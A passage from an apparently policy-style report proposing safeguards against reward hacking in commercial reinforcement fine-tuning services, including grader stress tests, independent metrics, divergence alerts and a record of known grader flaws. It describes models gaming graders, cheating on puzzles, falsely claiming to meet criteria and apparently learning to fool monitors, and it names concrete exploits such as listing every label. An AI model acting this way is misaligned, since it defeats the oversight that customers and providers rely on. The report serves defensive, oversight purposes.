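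A monitor that catches most hacks can still leave an incentive to hack. In one run, a correct answer earned 3.5 points and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.5. A hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With 90% of hacks caught, a hack earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, still more than an honest wrong answer. A larger penalty would have fixed that, but it would also have taken more points from honest work that the monitor flagged by mistake.

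Some models also appeared to learn how to fool their monitors. In runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. There were too few such runs to be sure of the cause, but using a monitor in the reward creates this risk because training then favors any response that gets past it.

Providers should therefore begin with monitors that alert the customer without changing the reward. A false alarm then takes someone a few minutes to read and doesn't damage the model. The classifier's good results also suggest a service that only the provider of a closed model could offer, because customers can't access the model's internal activity. But the classifier needed labeled examples of hacks from the same kind of task, so a provider couldn't use it for every job without first getting such examples.

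### Six proposals

The six proposals below are original, though several borrow methods from research, and none is existing practice at any of the four companies. Each comes with a test that an auditor or customer could use to check whether the provider complies.

| Proposal | Provider's duty | Customer's duty | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial grader test | Run standard bad responses through the grader before training starts | Add bad answers specific to the task; fix or explain each high score | Submit a grader that accepts every label at once; the service flags it |
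| Independent metric | Require a metric separate from the reward and run it on validation responses | Choose a metric that measures the real task | Submit the same grader as both reward and metric; the service rejects the job |
| Divergence alert | Notify the customer when reward rises by significantly more than the metric | Read the responses and decide whether to stop | Run a job with a planted flaw; the alert arrives before the job ends |
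| Exportable samples | Let the customer download responses with their prompts, scores and step numbers | Read a sample before release and store it safely | Download random responses from any step a month after the job |
| Checkpoint choice | Keep checkpoints from throughout the run, not only those with high rewards | Choose by the independent metric and retest on new prompts | Run a job with a planted flaw; a checkpoint from before the hack survives |
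| Record of known hacks | Publish grader flaws with their fixes and add a test for each | Report new hacks with private details removed | Report a new flaw; an entry and a test appear within 30 days |

### Testing graders without knowing the task

Providers don't need to know what a good answer looks like to produce many bad ones. From the customer's data file, a service could automatically create most of the bad answers suggested earlier for testing a grader by hand, such as one that lists every label. If any of these scored well, the service would show it to the customer before starting the job.

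*HARVE* (2026), a study of how to make reward models harder to fool, includes a test set of 1,203 pairs of responses. Each pair has one good response and one designed to trick the scorer. The 13 types of trick include invented authority, missing steps in an argument, flattery, answers to a different question and polished writing that hides mistakes. Some pairs come from law, policy and compliance. A provider could go further by using this test set to report how often the customer's judge prefers the bad response in each category.

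The standard set of bad answers wouldn't include a friendly but false promise of a refund, because only the shop knows its own policy, so the customer must add some bad answers too. The customer should also be able to overrule the test, since an empty answer may be correct when the task is to list the errors in a document that has none.

The test would require little computation. Grading five bad responses to each of 100 prompts would take 500 calls to the grader, slightly fewer than a single training step makes in Google's sample job. The service wouldn't have to generate responses with the customer's model or update any weights.

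A standard test will mainly catch simple exploits, but those may be the most important ones to fix. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to a word puzzle in a file and varied how hard it was to find. Hacking became less common each time the answer was harder to find. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the harder ones. But those models weren't training on the puzzle, and a model that makes thousands of attempts during RFT may find less obvious exploits.

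The service should tell the customer something like "none of 500 standard bad responses scored above 0.5" and list the types of bad response it tried, because a plain "passed" would overstate what the test can show. Customers would then know that the test hadn't covered hacks specific to their task.

### A required metric and an alert

The independent metric could be a stricter judge, a program that checks facts, or a regular review by experts. *Countdown-Code* shows why it is worth running throughout the job. Khalifa and colleagues checked whether each arithmetic answer was really correct but never used that result as a reward, so they could see test scores rise while true performance collapsed.

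Most customers don't have a perfect measure of the real task, but they can often improve on the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the grading criteria even when it had left out the required explanation, and the judge could give these responses high scores. The researchers regraded suspicious responses using a prompt that required quoting the supporting text for each criterion, and they removed credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading. A customer could use a similar prompt as the independent metric.

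Some customers would enter a useless metric just to get the job started. The provider can't judge whether a metric suits the task, but it can test the metric on the same bad responses it uses to test the grader. A metric that gives those responses high scores is a weak check. For small experiments, the provider could let customers skip the requirement, as long as it notes the exemption in the job's record.

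Once the service has both scores, it can calculate how much more the reward has risen than the metric:

Dₜ = (Gₜ − G₀) − (Mₜ − M₀)

Here G is the average reward on validation responses, M is the average of the independent metric on the same responses, t is the current step and 0 is the base model. If both scores range from 0 to 1 and each average comes from n responses, sampling error should rarely raise D above about 1.96/√n. This limit is cautious because it treats the four averages as independent and assumes the scores vary as much as possible.

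In the earlier invented run where the expert's pass rate peaked at step 20, D is 0.02 at that step, 0.13 at step 30 and 0.24 at step 40. With 100 validation responses, the limit is about 0.20, so the alert would come at step 40. With 400 responses, the limit drops to about 0.10 and the alert would come at step 30. A lenient grader wouldn't trigger the alert if its scores rose in parallel with the expert's.

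Better validation costs money. If a job generates 512 training responses per step and validates every ten steps, using 400 responses each time would add about 8% to the responses it generates. The second metric adds to the cost, and only an automatic one could run that often. For a large job, this is cheap compared with training a model the customer can't use. For a 20-step job, it may be enough to validate the base model, a checkpoint from the middle of training and the final model.

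An alert shouldn't stop the job by itself, because generous partial credit can make the reward rise faster than a strict metric even when the model is improving. The customer needs to read some of the model's responses to tell whether that is happening. If the customer doesn't respond to the alert, pausing the job would be a sensible default, provided the service lets them resume it.

### Samples, privacy and checkpoints

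Customers can't investigate an alert without the responses that caused it. A useful export would include a random sample of responses from each step and the highest-scoring responses, with both scores for each. Because providers can close products, as OpenAI has done with Evals, customers should be able to keep the export afterward.

Inspection raises a privacy problem because prompts may contain medical records, contracts or customer complaints. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* promises that customers' inputs and outputs remain private and that AWS won't share them with model developers. None of the proposals requires provider staff to read the data. The service already sends each response to the grader, so it could run the other checks in the same environment and save the export directly to the customer's storage.

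The customer then has a duty to protect that copy. It may contain personal details that the model repeated from a prompt, so the customer should limit who can read it and decide when to delete it.

The services' current checkpoint rules favor late or high-scoring models, which may be the ones that hack the reward most. A provider could keep one checkpoint from each fifth of the run, plus the one with the best independent score. On AWS and Google, each checkpoint would be a small adapter, so storage should be cheap.

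Choosing the checkpoint with the best independent score introduces some luck, and rerunning a job several times adds more. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve other AI systems, lets agents test their work repeatedly on validation tasks, but a separate grading service keeps the final test tasks hidden. That service tests the chosen system only once and gives the agent no feedback. An RFT service could use the same safeguard by holding back a set of prompts.

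### A record of known hacks

Security companies publish known software flaws so that others can fix them. RFT providers could do the same for flaws in graders. Each entry would describe the type of grader, the flaw, the sign that revealed it and the fix. A typical entry would be "Text search accepts several labels", and it wouldn't need to identify the customer who found the flaw.

EleutherAI has built something similar for research, a coding testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a matching verifier that accepts it. A provider could use this structure to check its own tools. Whenever it added a flaw to the record, it would also add a grader with that flaw and confirm that the adversarial test caught it.

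Publishing hacks is risky because future models may learn from the descriptions. Jose and Stastny found that a model trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking favorably picked up hacking faster in later training. Golechha and colleagues found that such documents taught models about particular hacks but mostly didn't make the models more likely to use those hacks without encouragement. The public record should therefore explain flaws and fixes in general terms, and providers could keep working exploits in their private tests.

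A record would also help decide who pays for a failed run. Google's insurance partners use data on a customer's security to price cover. Nobody could price cover for reward hacking without knowing roughly how often it happens and which checks prevent it. With that information, a provider might offer a discount on a second run to customers who completed every check and still got a hacked model.

### A worked example from Fireworks

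Fireworks, another company that hosts RFT, has a good example of how to document grader flaws. Its *Reward-Driven Summarizer* trains Llama 3.1 8B to summarize news articles in 50 tokens or fewer. It goes through four versions of the reward and gives the code for each, a sample of the model's output and an explanation of what to change next.

| What the reward measures | What the model wrote | A weakness in the code |
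|---|---|---|
| Length only | One ten-word sentence | An empty answer gets full marks |
| Length and shared wording with the article | A string of keywords with little grammar | Copying the first 50 words scores about as high as possible |
| Length and shared wording with a list of key facts | A clear but clipped summary | Copying phrases from the list scores well |
| Length, key facts and fluency | A polished paragraph | Nothing penalizes a false detail |

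Fireworks describes the problems in the first two samples and the clipped style that the final version fixes. The weaknesses in the last column come from reading Fireworks' code. Still, a customer learns more from this sequence than from advice to make a grader hard to exploit, because each flaw appears next to its effect. OpenAI's notebook on patient cases is more detailed and includes test scores, but it requires more background knowledge. Google could add a short example like this one to its quickstart.

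The final version also supports the earlier argument for multiplying scores. Fireworks' code takes the square root of the product of the key-fact and fluency scores, although Fireworks calls the formula a weighted average. A fluent paragraph that misses every key fact therefore gets a low score.

The example still needs an independent check. The instructions set a limit of 50 tokens, but the code counts words. The final sample has 36 words and, according to Fireworks, 47 tokens. At that ratio, a 50-word summary would have about 65 tokens and still pass.

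The same sample summary says that an explosion killed three deputies "during explosives training". The article says only that they appeared to be handling explosives at a training facility. Fireworks lists the "training context" among the summary's strengths. A second metric that checked each statement against the article would probably have caught the mistake.
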